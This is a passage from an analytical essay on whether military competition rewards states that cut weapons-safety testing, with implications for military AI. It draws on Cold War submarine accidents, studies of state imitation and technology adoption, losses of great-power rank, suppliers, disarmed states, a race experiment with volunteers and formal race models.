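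The example still gives reason to worry about military AI, because the states able to build the most advanced systems are likely to be among the leading powers. Those states may be bolder than the average state even if boldness seldom benefits a state.

A state that wants influence does not necessarily have reason to cut safety. Doing so may get it a weapon sooner, but a bad accident can destroy other forms of influence it may want, such as allies who trust its equipment, customers who buy it and neighbours who allow it into their territory.

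### Soviet and American nuclear submarines

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States were under heavy pressure to keep up with each other. Both began putting nuclear reactors into submarines in the 1950s, and both had serious accidents.

| Accidents up to 1991 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear submarines that sank | 4, one of which the navy raised | 2 |
| Deaths in those sinkings | about 115 | 228 |
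| Naval reactor accidents known to have killed people | at least 3 | none reported |

The Soviet boats in the first row are K-8, K-429, K-219 and Komsomolets. The American ones are *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, which sank with everyone on board, so the United States lost more men in sinkings. The records differ most in reactor accidents. In July 1961 the cooling system failed on K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles. The boat had no backup, so the crew had to improvise one inside the reactor compartment, and eight men died of radiation within weeks. A reactor accident on K-27 killed nine in 1968, and an explosion during the refuelling of another submarine near Vladivostok killed ten in 1985. The Soviet fleet was larger, but not by enough to explain such a difference.

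Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American naval reactor programme for three decades, had his engineers operate a full-scale reactor on land before the first nuclear submarine put to sea. The United States still kept its lead. *Nautilus* sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, about three and a half years before the first Soviet nuclear submarine. The American missile submarine *George Washington* entered service in late 1959, roughly a year ahead of the Soviet K-19. Soviet haste may have narrowed the gap, but after its accident K-19 spent a long period out of service while a shipyard replaced its reactors.

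The US Navy was also incautious at times. Before *Thresher*'s final dive in 1963, the shipyard had checked only 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound. About 14 per cent of those were substandard, yet the submarine sailed with the rest unchecked. The Navy then set up a programme called SUBSAFE, which requires documented proof that every part keeping the sea out has passed inspection. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since. That was *Scorpion*, which had not yet been certified under SUBSAFE when it sank in 1968. The cause of its loss remains disputed.

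The US Army also ran small reactors, and in January 1961 one of them exploded in Idaho and killed its three operators. Pulling a single control rod out too far by hand was enough to cause the accident. Two services of the same state had very different safety records, which would complicate any attempt to label whole countries careful or reckless.

Taking risks brought the Soviet navy some advantages. The submarines that NATO called the Alfa class could exceed 40 knots, faster than any American submarine of the time, thanks partly to a compact reactor cooled by liquid metal. Nine people had died as a result of testing the same general type of reactor on K-27. The Alfas were also difficult to maintain in port, because the metal had to stay hot or it would solidify, and the navy had retired all but one by about 1990. The American approach had a political benefit. Foreign governments let American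 nuclear warships into more than 150 ports, which they probably would not have done if the reactors had often killed crew members.

The Soviet Union's collapse does not by itself show that laxity failed. Mikhail Gorbachev wrote in 2006 that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster was perhaps the real cause of the collapse, more than his own reforms, but he was not a neutral judge of those reforms. The Soviet Union also had a stagnant economy, falling oil revenue, a costly war in Afghanistan and republics that wanted to leave. Rendall observes that it competed harder than the West but from a smaller material base. A poorer country may both cut more corners and lose the contest without the first causing the second. No one can say how a more careful Soviet navy would have fared. It might have had fewer submarines when it most needed them, or more that were fit for sea.

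With only two rivals and one outcome, no method can separate these causes. The Soviet collapse also did not remove the trait. Russia inherited the submarines, the shipyards and most of the officers, and in August 2000 a faulty torpedo exploded and sank the *Kursk*, killing all 118 men on board.

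## Copying, lost rank and replaced rulers as substitutes for state death

Lax submarine safety survived the end of the Soviet Union. A practice can also disappear while the state survives. A government may replace its own methods with a rival's. A great power may drop to the second rank, a ruler may lose power after losing a war, and a ministry may cancel a weapon and stop buying from the firm that made it. Any of these might select for recklessness now that conquest no longer does, if it happens often enough and harms careful states, rulers or firms more than reckless ones.

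### Imitating the winner

Waltz argued that competition not only eliminates states but also makes them more alike, because they imitate the military innovations of the most capable among them. His main example is the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in advance. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the major continental powers and Japan copied it. Britain and the United States held back, which Waltz attributed to their distance from the contest.

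General staffs spread within a few decades without any state having to die. But states copy whatever seems to have won, and in 1870 that was Prussia's thorough preparation. A general staff draws up railway timetables, runs war games and studies past mistakes.

Alexander Wendt, a theorist who holds that states' interests depend on ideas they share, called the elimination of states "natural selection" and copying between them "cultural selection" in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). He thought natural selection was weak among modern states because even small and feeble ones rarely die. He added that copying depends on a shared idea of success. A government that admires whoever fields a weapon first will copy different states from one that admires whoever has the fewest accidents.

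### How sovereign states displaced leagues of cities

Imitation can help remove a whole type of state. According to Spruyt's *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994), three kinds of state competed in Europe in the early fourteenth century. Sovereign territorial states had a single authority within fixed borders. City-states had borders but often no clear hierarchy inside them. City-leagues, such as the Hanseatic League of northern trading towns, had neither. City-states and city-leagues did well at first, but by about 1650 both had lost out to sovereign territorial states.

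Part of the reason was competition. Kings could centralise the courts, standardise coins and weights, and stop their subjects from enjoying common benefits without paying for them, all of which also helped them wage war. But Spruyt gives as much weight to recognition. Rulers preferred to deal with other sovereign rulers, who could bind their subjects to an agreement. It was often unclear whom a league's negotiators spoke for, and the Hanseatic League avoided giving foreign governments a full list of its member towns. People and towns also defected to the sovereign states or copied their institutions.

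For military AI, recognition could favour careful states. Allies who plan to link their air defences must decide whose software to trust with their aircraft, and a state with documented tests can make a more credible promise than one without. The United States had a similar advantage when it asked for its nuclear warships to be allowed into foreign ports. Recognition gives a careful state no such help against an enemy, because an enemy isn't looking for a reliable partner.

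The change took more than three centuries in Europe. It went faster elsewhere, and Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, attributes much of state formation outside Europe to external pressure. Both cases concern a state's basic constitution, which is far harder to change than a test schedule.

### Two centuries of technology adoption

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad asked whether governments let in new technology faster when competition among states is more intense. They tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008, and added about 16,000 observations to an existing dataset. They measured the yearly change in the logarithm of units per person, which is roughly a growth rate. They stopped counting a technology once it was outdated, so that a country sending fewer telegrams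 because it had telephones wouldn't appear backward.

Their measure of competition is how widely power is spread. They take each state's average share, π, of six world totals: population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. For n states, the concentration of power is

√[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

The concentration index equals 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state holds all the power. If two of 195 states each hold 20 per cent of world power and the others share the rest equally, the index is 0.28. If three states split that 40 per cent equally, it is 0.22.

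Milner and Solstad find that a one-standard-deviation fall in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, is associated with a rise in adoption from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. This 31 per cent increase is larger than the effects they find for war, civil war or a change of regime. Changes in concentration also help to predict later changes in adoption, which is some evidence that concentration affects adoption rather than the reverse.

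The main test uses more than 80,000 observations, but the concentration of power has only one value for the whole world each year, so the evidence is closer to 188 yearly data points. Milner and Solstad also ran the test on the yearly data and again found a strong relationship. Even 188 somewhat overstates the evidence, because power shifts slowly and one year is much like the next.

They explain the result with a model in which a government decides how much to support a new technology, while firms that would lose by it lobby against it and consumers lobby for it. With probability p, the country then gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength lies somewhere between −γ and γ. The competitiveness of the system is τ = p/γ. If γ is large, most disputes are so lopsided that the weaker side backs down, and a little more technology seldom changes the result. The government chooses the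 level of support s that maximises

3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s),

where V is what the country can expect from disputes, g_f is the firms' gain or loss from the technology itself and g_c is the consumers'. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. As τ rises, V matters more and the government gives way less to those who want to block the technology.

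Milner and Solstad mention "prohibitive safety standards" among the barriers that governments can put up, so in their model stronger competition could well weaken standards. But they measured adoption, and a country can build railways faster by subsidising them while still inspecting every bridge. A 31 per cent rise in adoption therefore doesn't show how many safety tests were skipped.

The finding also gives some reason to doubt that rivalry between the United States and China will push the whole world to adopt technology hastily. A system with two dominant powers is concentrated, and adoption tends to be slower in concentrated systems. However, Milner and Solstad warn that their theory may fit the most advanced military technology less well, because a few dominant powers can agree to withhold it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology.

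### Does war teach clear lessons?

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues more broadly that competition shapes societies from the inside. In a 2015 article he called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. People can use a technology in many ways, but military and economic competition narrows the choice. Technology opens a door, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Once one group uses a technology to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to the fitter group.

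*Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to the internal structure of states, treating competitive pressure and technology as the forces that shape it. If this reasoning holds for courts, taxes and armies, it could also hold for test offices.

This argument depends heavily on the word "eventually". Dafoe himself holds that people who stress human choice and people who stress constraint can both be right at different scales of analysis. Over several centuries, armies that refused gunpowder lost to those that had it, but a government may have a good deal of freedom in how it tests a drone over ten years.

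Competition doesn't affect every state in the same way. The Oyo Empire in West Africa and Mysore in southern India both faced growing military competition in the late eighteenth century. Mysore replaced its tax farmers with officials who answered to the capital. Oyo kept collecting tribute through subordinate rulers, because direct rule is expensive where there are few people and roads.

J. C. Sharman raises a more basic objection in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), a history of early European expansion. He rejects the idea that constant fighting taught Europeans a superior way of war. He argues that wars are too rare, and their results have too many causes, for armies to learn reliably from them. Sharman also points out that armies sometimes adopt foreign weapons and drill because these look modern, whether or not they work.

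Some arithmetic supports him. If reckless armies beat careful ones 55 per cent of the time, an observer would need to see nearly 400 wars between the two to be reasonably sure that the difference was not luck. The Correlates of War project lists 38 wars between states from 1946 to 2007, or about one every twenty months. At that rate the observer would have to wait some 600 years, even if every war were between a reckless army and a careful one. But if reckless armies won 75 per cent of the time, 16 wars would be enough, which would take about 26 years.

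AI makes the lessons of a victory harder to identify. *Engines of Power* contrasts narrow inventions such as the aircraft carrier with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which matter more but which theories of military innovation have mostly ignored. A rival can count carriers and see what they sink, but it is much harder to tell how much of a victory came from better software in logistics, intelligence and maintenance, and harder still to tell how much came from testing it for six months instead of two years.

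Sharman's objection is strong against the claim that competition reliably finds the best practice, but weaker against the claim that competition spreads recklessness, because governments can copy a practice without good evidence that it works. If they misread wars at random, copying produces drift that favours neither recklessness nor caution. If their errors consistently favour recklessness, copying could spread it.

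### What a rival can see

One reason to expect this bias is that a government can learn from parades, satellite pictures, export brochures and video from the front that a rival has fielded a weapon, but it can seldom learn how many trials came first. Armed forces also like to keep their accidents secret. Moscow, for example, hid the reactor accident on the submarine K-19 for almost three decades.

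Suppose a state fields 100 weapons early. Sixty work and bring a gain of 10 each, while forty fail at a cost of 20 each. The state loses an average of 2 per weapon and would have done better to wait. But a rival that learns of all sixty successes and only ten of the failures sees an average gain of 5.7. Players in the race models compare true payoffs, including the losses from accidents. Governments that see successes more clearly than failures would copy early fielding even where it makes them worse off.

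The rival doesn't know about the skipped tests, so it copies only the delivery date, then finds that it can't meet that date without skipping tests of its own. The first state may instead have been careful and better at engineering, in which case the rival cuts safety to match a state that didn't.

A government can also copy a rival's decision to scrap regulation, because that decision is public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls giving up regulation for a supposed lead the "Regulation Sacrifice". It argues that governments don't have to choose between security and regulation. That would make copying a rival's deregulation a mistake, but it doesn't show that governments won't do it.

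Some failures do become public. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, and investigators published some of what went wrong. States can also deliberately publicise their precautions. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described them in a public speech in December 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. It later did, though its own worries about control may have been enough to make it do so anyway.

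States copy each other quickly enough for copying to replace elimination as a form of selection, and this copying probably favours speed as long as accidents stay secret. But governments aren't forced to copy, because one that declines still survives and can influence what others copy by publishing its test methods.

### Great powers that lost their rank

Rendall replies that although state death is rare, staying a great power is much harder than surviving. The Correlates of War project also lists the major powers, and states have lost that rank seven times since 1900.

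| Power | Lost the rank | Regained it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1917 | 1922 |
| Austria-Hungary | 1918 | never |
| Germany | 1918 | 1925 |
| France | 1940 | 1945 |
| Italy | 1943 | never |
| Germany | 1945 | 1991 |
| Japan | 1945 | 1991 |

From 1900 to 1945 the major powers held their rank for a combined total of about 314 years and lost it seven times, a rate of 2.2 per cent a year. This is about four times the rate at which states died before 1945, and Rendall is right that rank is far less secure than statehood. But if careful powers lost their rank twice as often as reckless ones, the reckless share would still take about 150 years to rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

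The list has no losses after 1945, which many historians would dispute. Britain and France arguably stopped being great powers around the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced them to abandon an invasion of Egypt. Russia lost much of its power in 1991. Counting these three gives a rate of a little over 1 per cent a year since 1945. At that rate, selection would need roughly 250 to 300 years.

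A state that loses rank also loses less than one that is conquered. It keeps its engineers and its ministry of defence, and five of the seven states that lost rank later returned to the list. But fewer countries buy its weapons or send officers to its academies, so its methods spread less widely. A careful power that fell behind would keep its habits at home but have less influence abroad, which could be serious if only two or three powers set the pattern for military AI.

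All seven losses came in the two world wars, and they fell heavily on states that had started wars of conquest. They are some evidence about the effects of reckless foreign policy, but very little about the effects of poor testing. The German and American navies both entered the Second World War with torpedoes they had not properly tested. Off Norway in April 1940, German torpedoes ran too deep or exploded too early, and U-boat commanders missed several large British ships as a result. The American Mark 14 also ran too deep, partly because the navy had thought it too expensive to fire many live ones in peacetime, and engineers did not correct the last of its main faults until late 1943. Germany lost its rank in the war, but the United States came out of it stronger than any rival. It could withstand two years of bad torpedoes because its shipyards and factories outproduced everyone else's.

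### Rulers who lose wars

A ruler who loses a war may lose office even though the country survives, and the next ruler may bring new methods. Argentina's military junta seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, surrendered them to Britain on 14 June, and replaced its president, Leopoldo Galtieri, within days. But Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for twelve years after his army's defeat in Kuwait.

Political scientists disagree about how far such cases generalise. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson found in *War and the Survival of Political Leaders* (1995) that defeat and heavy losses raise the risk of removal for all types of leader. Alexandre Debs and H. E. Goemans found in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010) that the result of a war has relatively little effect on how long democratic leaders stay in office. It matters more for autocrats, who also have more to fear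 after losing office, since they may go to prison or die. Sarah Croco adds in *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011) that voters and elites punish leaders responsible for a lost war but tend to spare those who inherited it.

Croco's result is encouraging for selection, because selection works only if the punishment falls on whoever had the trait. With weapons, it often falls on someone else. Testing a major system can take ten years, and a leader who loses a war because of a faulty missile may be the third to hold office since the decision to skip its trials.

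Defeats are also too rare for selection to work quickly. There were 38 wars from 1946 to 2007, and about 140 states existed on average. If each war had removed one ruler, 0.4 per cent of rulers would have lost office this way each year, close to the rate at which states died before 1945. With the usual twofold difference, selection would take more than 700 years. Some wars brought down more than one ruler, but many brought down none.

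Rulers usually leave office because of elections, term limits, coups, illness or scandal. These causes don't remove careful rulers in particular, and the policy changes that follow only weaken selection.

Defeat wouldn't necessarily remove careful rulers anyway. In the Falklands War, more than a dozen Argentine bombs hit British ships without exploding, largely because pilots had to drop them from so low that the fuzes had no time to arm. Test drops on ships from that height would probably have revealed the problem. If the junta had run such tests, it might have sunk enough of the British fleet to stay in power.

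### Suppliers and weapons programmes

Below the level of the state, elimination is common. The US Army found in a 2011 review that it had spent more than a billion dollars a year since 1996 on programmes it later cancelled. Arms makers disappear too. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that the number of its main aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s, mostly through mergers. Over thirty years, that is a loss of 7 to 8 per cent a year, slightly more than the rate for listed companies in general. The earlier estimate for firms, a little over forty years, therefore applies almost unchanged to arms suppliers. Programmes can disappear much faster, since a ministry can cancel one with a single decision.

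Weapons suppliers are the only case where removal is frequent enough to matter, but the buyer decides which ones are removed. A ministry selects for careful suppliers if it cancels unreliable weapons, and for hasty ones if it gives the contract to whoever delivers first.

The United States has cancelled one weapon that it rushed into production and kept another. The army tried to get the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun quickly by combining existing parts and starting production before the tests were over. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985, after it had cost about 1.8 billion dollars and performed badly in trials. The F-35 fighter also went into production long before its makers had finished testing it. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, called this "acquisition malpractice" in 2012, and repairs to early aircraft were expensive. But the programme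 was too big to cancel, with suppliers in most American states and buyers among the country's closest allies, and more than a thousand F-35s have been built.

Buyers learn faster in war. Ukraine gives its drone units points for hits they can prove on video, and the units can exchange the points for equipment they choose. A maker whose drones miss or lose their signal will soon run out of customers. The scheme rewards reliability, at least the kind a camera can record. It does less to reveal whether a targeting system sometimes picks out civilians or friendly troops, since a unit has no reason to submit video of such cases.

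Rare failures are the hardest to select against. Suppose a supplier saves six months by leaving in a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. A buyer who runs 300 trials has only a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. If the fault doesn't appear, the fast supplier looks as good as the careful one and delivers sooner. The fault may then appear after the army has bought thousands of the systems. This is the usual worry with AI systems, because unusual battlefield conditions can bring out behaviour that never occurred on a test range.

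A buyer can ask for the supplier's own test records instead, but may not be in a strong position to do so. Kruck and his co-authors describe how even the United States, the leading military AI power, has struggled to keep control of innovation that private experts drive, and has tried one form of control after another. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy relies explicitly on private companies and the hundreds of billions they are investing. The title refers to the strategy's aim of having the newest commercial models in military use within thirty days of their release. This leaves little time for trials and favours suppliers who can do without them.

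Congress set up an independent office for operational testing in 1983, and by law a major weapon normally cannot go into full production until that office has reported on its trials. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half. The cut will probably make it easier for hasty suppliers to win contracts, but it was a political decision that a later secretary or Congress can reverse.

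## Cutting safety out of fear of defeat

Governments can cut safety because they expect a defeat that hasn't happened. When Hegseth halved the Pentagon's weapons testing office, the United States had not lost a war to a country that tests its weapons less. Records of state deaths don't capture such decisions.

A related objection is that few states may die because nearly all of them compete hard enough to survive. Polio kills almost nobody in a country where all parents vaccinate their children, but that doesn't mean they can safely stop. Likewise, the low death rate among states might be good evidence of how well they respond to the pressure to compete, but very weak evidence of what would happen to a state that ignored it.

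### How a low death rate could hide strong pressure

Suppose that 198 of 200 states compete hard, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of dying in a given year. The other two don't compete, and each has a 5 per cent chance. Refusing to compete makes a state 500 times as likely to die, but the overall death rate is only 0.06 per cent a year, or about one state every eight years. Once the two are gone, the overall rate falls to 0.01 per cent and the world looks safer, but a state that stopped competing would still face a 5 per cent chance of dying each year.

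Game theorists know this problem well. A penalty that everyone believes in keeps everyone in line, so nobody ever sees it applied.

The objection shows a weakness in the earlier arithmetic, which assumed that half of all states were careful. If only 1 per cent were careful, they account for about 120 of the 12,000 state-years since 1945. Suppose also that the two conquered states, South Vietnam and Kuwait, were both careful. Careful states would then have died at a rate of 1.7 per cent a year, a hundred times the average. At that rate, a careful state would still have had an even chance of lasting 41 years, which is a long time in the development of AI. But this estimate rests on two deaths and an invented share of careful states, and a government that took it seriously would not be reassured.

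The objection assumes that nearly all states compete hard, which is false for the world as a whole. Ireland spends roughly a quarter of one per cent of its national income on defence and has no fighter jets. New Zealand disbanded its air combat force in 2001. South Vietnam, by contrast, had about a million men under arms, counting militia, a few years before it fell. The objection is more plausible for the great powers, which watch one another closely and all spend heavily. We have to study states that refused to compete to learn what happens to them.

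### Countries without armies

About twenty countries have no army. Most are very small, such as Liechtenstein, which abolished its army in 1868. Costa Rica is larger and has had a hostile neighbour. José Figueres, who had just won a civil war, abolished the army on 1 December 1948. Within two weeks, armed exiles crossed the border from Nicaragua with the support of its dictator, Anastasio Somoza. Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States, which sent investigators and got both governments to sign a pact of friendship. When exiles invaded again in January 1955, the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each, and the invasion soon failed.

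In 2010 Nicaraguan troops occupied a small stretch of wetland on the border with Costa Rica. Costa Rica took the case to the International Court of Justice and won in 2015. Altman finds that small seizures like this are still common, and an army might have deterred this one. But the worst Costa Rica suffered from not having an army was temporarily losing control of the wetland.

Costa Rica, which has no army, owes its survival in large part to the United States, which would not have let Nicaragua annex it. Iceland also has no army, and it belongs to NATO. It had no army in May 1940 either, when British troops landed uninvited to keep the island out of German hands. The British left the Icelandic government in office. Iceland was lucky to be occupied by Britain rather than Germany, which had invaded Denmark and Norway a month earlier.

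None of the countries without armies has died, but there are too few of them to show that having no army is safe. If they have been without one for forty years on average, that is about 800 state-years. At the rate of conquest since 1945, we would expect 0.14 deaths in that time. If having no army made a state ten times as likely to die, we would expect 1.4 deaths, with still a roughly one in four chance of seeing none. These cases refute the idea that a state without an army dies quickly, but they can't rule out that having no army greatly increases a small risk.

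A careful state, as defined here, also gives up far less than Costa Rica did, because it still builds the weapons, only later. If a country can survive for 75 years with no army, a delay of a year or two for testing is unlikely to be fatal in similar circumstances. But Costa Rica could disarm because no great power regarded it as a rival, whereas China and the United States regard each other as rivals.

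### Weapons that states gave up

States that have given up nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to military AI, because they renounced a weapon that others kept. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as its border wars ended and its white government prepared to hand over power. Nobody has attacked it since. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory in the 1990s. Kazakhstan has remained independent and at peace. Belarus still exists as a state but has become heavily dependent on Russia, which now stations nuclear weapons there.

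Governments remember the case of Ukraine, which gave up about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than any country had except Russia and the United States. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but none of them committed to send troops if another broke the promise. Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons because it would need them to deter Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and tried to take the whole country in 2022.

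A working Ukrainian deterrent might well have prevented both attacks. But Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to gain control of the arsenal. In the meantime it would have been poor and isolated, and Russia would have had a reason to attack early. Ukraine has also survived as a state so far, thanks to its own army and foreign weapons. Its case is therefore strong evidence that giving up a weapon can do a state great harm, but weaker evidence that it leads to the state's elimination. The case may matter more for its effect on beliefs than as evidence, since any government asked to give up a powerful weapon can now point to Ukraine.

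The United States also gave up biological weapons when President Nixon ended its programme in November 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby. Going without biological weapons did not lead to an American defeat, and the Soviet Union gained no known advantage from its secret programme. This is the best historical case against the objection because the two states were competing hard in almost everything else. However, the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. There may be no such substitute for AI if it comes to run the rest of a country's defences.

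### Foresight and selection

Fear of defeat depends on foresight, unlike selection as Alchian and Waltz used the idea. A government acts on its belief about what will happen if it falls behind, so it can cut safety within months, before anything has happened. The number of states that have died matters only as evidence for that belief.

A government that weighs its options will skip tests if

(fall in the chance of defeat × cost of defeat) > (rise in the chance of an accident × cost of an accident).

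Suppose a government counts defeat as a loss of 100 and an accident as a loss of 30, and skipping the tests raises the chance of an accident from 5 to 20 per cent. Skipping them then adds 4.5 to its expected loss from accidents. If the government believes that an earlier weapon would lower its chance of defeat from 10 to 8 per cent, its expected loss from defeat falls by 2, so it should keep testing. If it believes that the chance would fall from 20 to 10 per cent, that expected loss falls by 10 and it should skip the tests, even though the rival may be doing exactly the same thing in both cases.

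The defeat that a government fears can be smaller than state death, such as losing an island, a crisis or an election, and these losses are much more common than conquest. So the objection is right that states can face strong pressure even when few of them die. But this pressure depends on what governments believe, and a government that believes something else can resist it.

### Why prudent states may take risks

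Fear can be reasonable even if a rival has no sensible motive to attack. Mearsheimer argues this against Waltz, who thought sensible states need only defend themselves and form coalitions.

A prudent state cannot rely on deterrence, because a foolish rival may start a war it is likely to lose. It also cannot count on its allies to balance in time. Even if no such rival exists today, one may appear later. Mearsheimer concludes that a prudent state should try to be much stronger than its rivals and should accept risks to get there, possibly including preventive war. He asks whether Britain, France or the Soviet Union would not have done better to attack Germany in 1936 than to wait. On China, he similarly argues that if Waltz is right that great powers often act foolishly, it makes sense for the United States to pursue risky policies to preserve its lead. A foolish rival will then feel more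 threatened and become more aggressive, so the prudent state's precautions partly cause the danger it feared.

This argument doesn't depend on selection and requires hardly any evidence about the rival, since it is enough that the rival might someday act foolishly. That makes it hard to refute, but it supports cutting tests much less than it may seem to. Mearsheimer's prudent state takes risks to gain a clear margin of strength, which should discourage even a foolish opponent. An untested weapon adds to that margin only if it works. If it fails in public, the state looks weaker than it is, and a foolish rival is especially likely to act on appearances. A prudent state might therefore spend more on military AI and still test it thoroughly.

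### An experiment with 338 volunteers

The race models make assumptions about how players react to competition. Fernández Domingos and Han tested these assumptions in an online experiment, published in July 2026, in which randomly paired volunteers played rival companies racing for technological supremacy.

In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe way of developing their technology. As in the 2019 race model, an unsafe move advanced a player by one and a half steps instead of one. Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 per cent chance of ending each time, so players did not know which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth two pounds, and tied players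 got 50 each.

As in that model, the risk of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves, but here only winners faced it. For a winner who had played unsafely throughout, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

These rules heavily reward a narrow lead. The table gives a player's average earnings in a nine-round race (the expected length) against a rival who always plays safe.

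| Player's unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single unsafe move nearly doubles the player's earnings at every level of risk, because a half-step lead wins the whole prize. The rival is left with about 9 points. Players therefore had good reason to fear falling even slightly behind, though such a small lead is seldom so decisive in real arms races.

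Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by their choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its members played unsafely 64 per cent of the time.

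People were more likely to play unsafely if their rival had just done so, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4 depending on the statistical model. At the upper figure, a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe move would rise to about 70 per cent. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safely, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). If the player's own last move had been unsafe, the effect disappeared or reversed. In a simpler model without these distinctions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafely, but not significantly so.

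The finding about rivals is stronger but still uncertain. In the planned regression, which allows some pairs to be generally more unsafe than others, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings are exploratory and that the associations may not be causal, since each move depends on everything that came before it. Their models also leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

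Finally, they fitted an evolutionary model with the three strategies of the 2019 race and a fourth, which starts unsafely and then copies the rival's last move. The model came closest to the volunteers' behaviour with weak selection (β = 0.01) and a 5 per cent chance that a player switched to a random strategy. At that β, a player who has earned 50 points less than another adopts the other's strategy with a probability of 62 per cent, only slightly above 50 per cent. At β = 2, the researchers' reference value, the switch would be practically certain.

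So the volunteers did not behave like players under strong selection, and they had little chance to, because each ran only one race against one rival and nobody was eliminated. They reacted to an opponent's behaviour within a few minutes, which supports the idea that unsafe conduct can spread through fear or retaliation without anyone disappearing. But the game was very different from decision-making in a defence ministry. A cabinet has advisers, years to decide and far more than two pounds at stake, and a weapons accident can kill people on both sides, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the winner.

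### Races between states that calculate

Formal models of players who calculate their best strategy, with no volunteers or evolution involved, give similar results. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to introduce a powerful military technology that may cause a disaster for all of them. Each state can give up some safety to perform better in the race. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory.

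A formula that economists often use for contests shows why. If two states have performances x and y, the first wins with probability

x^k / (x^k + y^k),

where k measures decisiveness. Suppose a state can raise its performance by a tenth by skipping tests, and its rival does nothing. With k = 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 per cent. With k = 10, it rises to 72 per cent. If a disaster would cost the state twice as much as victory is worth, it should accept an added disaster risk of about 1 per cent in the first race and 11 per cent in the second. If the rival skips tests too, the advantage disappears and both live with the danger.

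The race in the experiment was extremely decisive, which may be why so many people played unsafely. It is unclear how decisive military AI is. A lead in software that finds weaknesses in enemy networks might matter enormously for a few weeks, while a slightly better logistics system would rarely decide a war.

In this model, learning about a rival's capabilities can reduce or increase the danger. Suppose skipping tests saves six months. A state that discovers it is three years ahead or three years behind has little to gain by skipping them, but one that discovers it is two months behind could take the lead. Openness therefore reduces the temptation to skip tests when rivals are far apart, and may increase it when they are nearly level.

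In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state that is behind its rival will deploy a risky technology. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, it holds back unless it catches up. The situation is more dangerous when hostility is intense and the state that is behind is capable. China and the United States would fit that description better than most pairs of rivals if relations between them became bad enough.

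*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though achieving the technology has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational if others would expose them to the same danger anyway. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms increases the danger because it moves resources from safety to speed.

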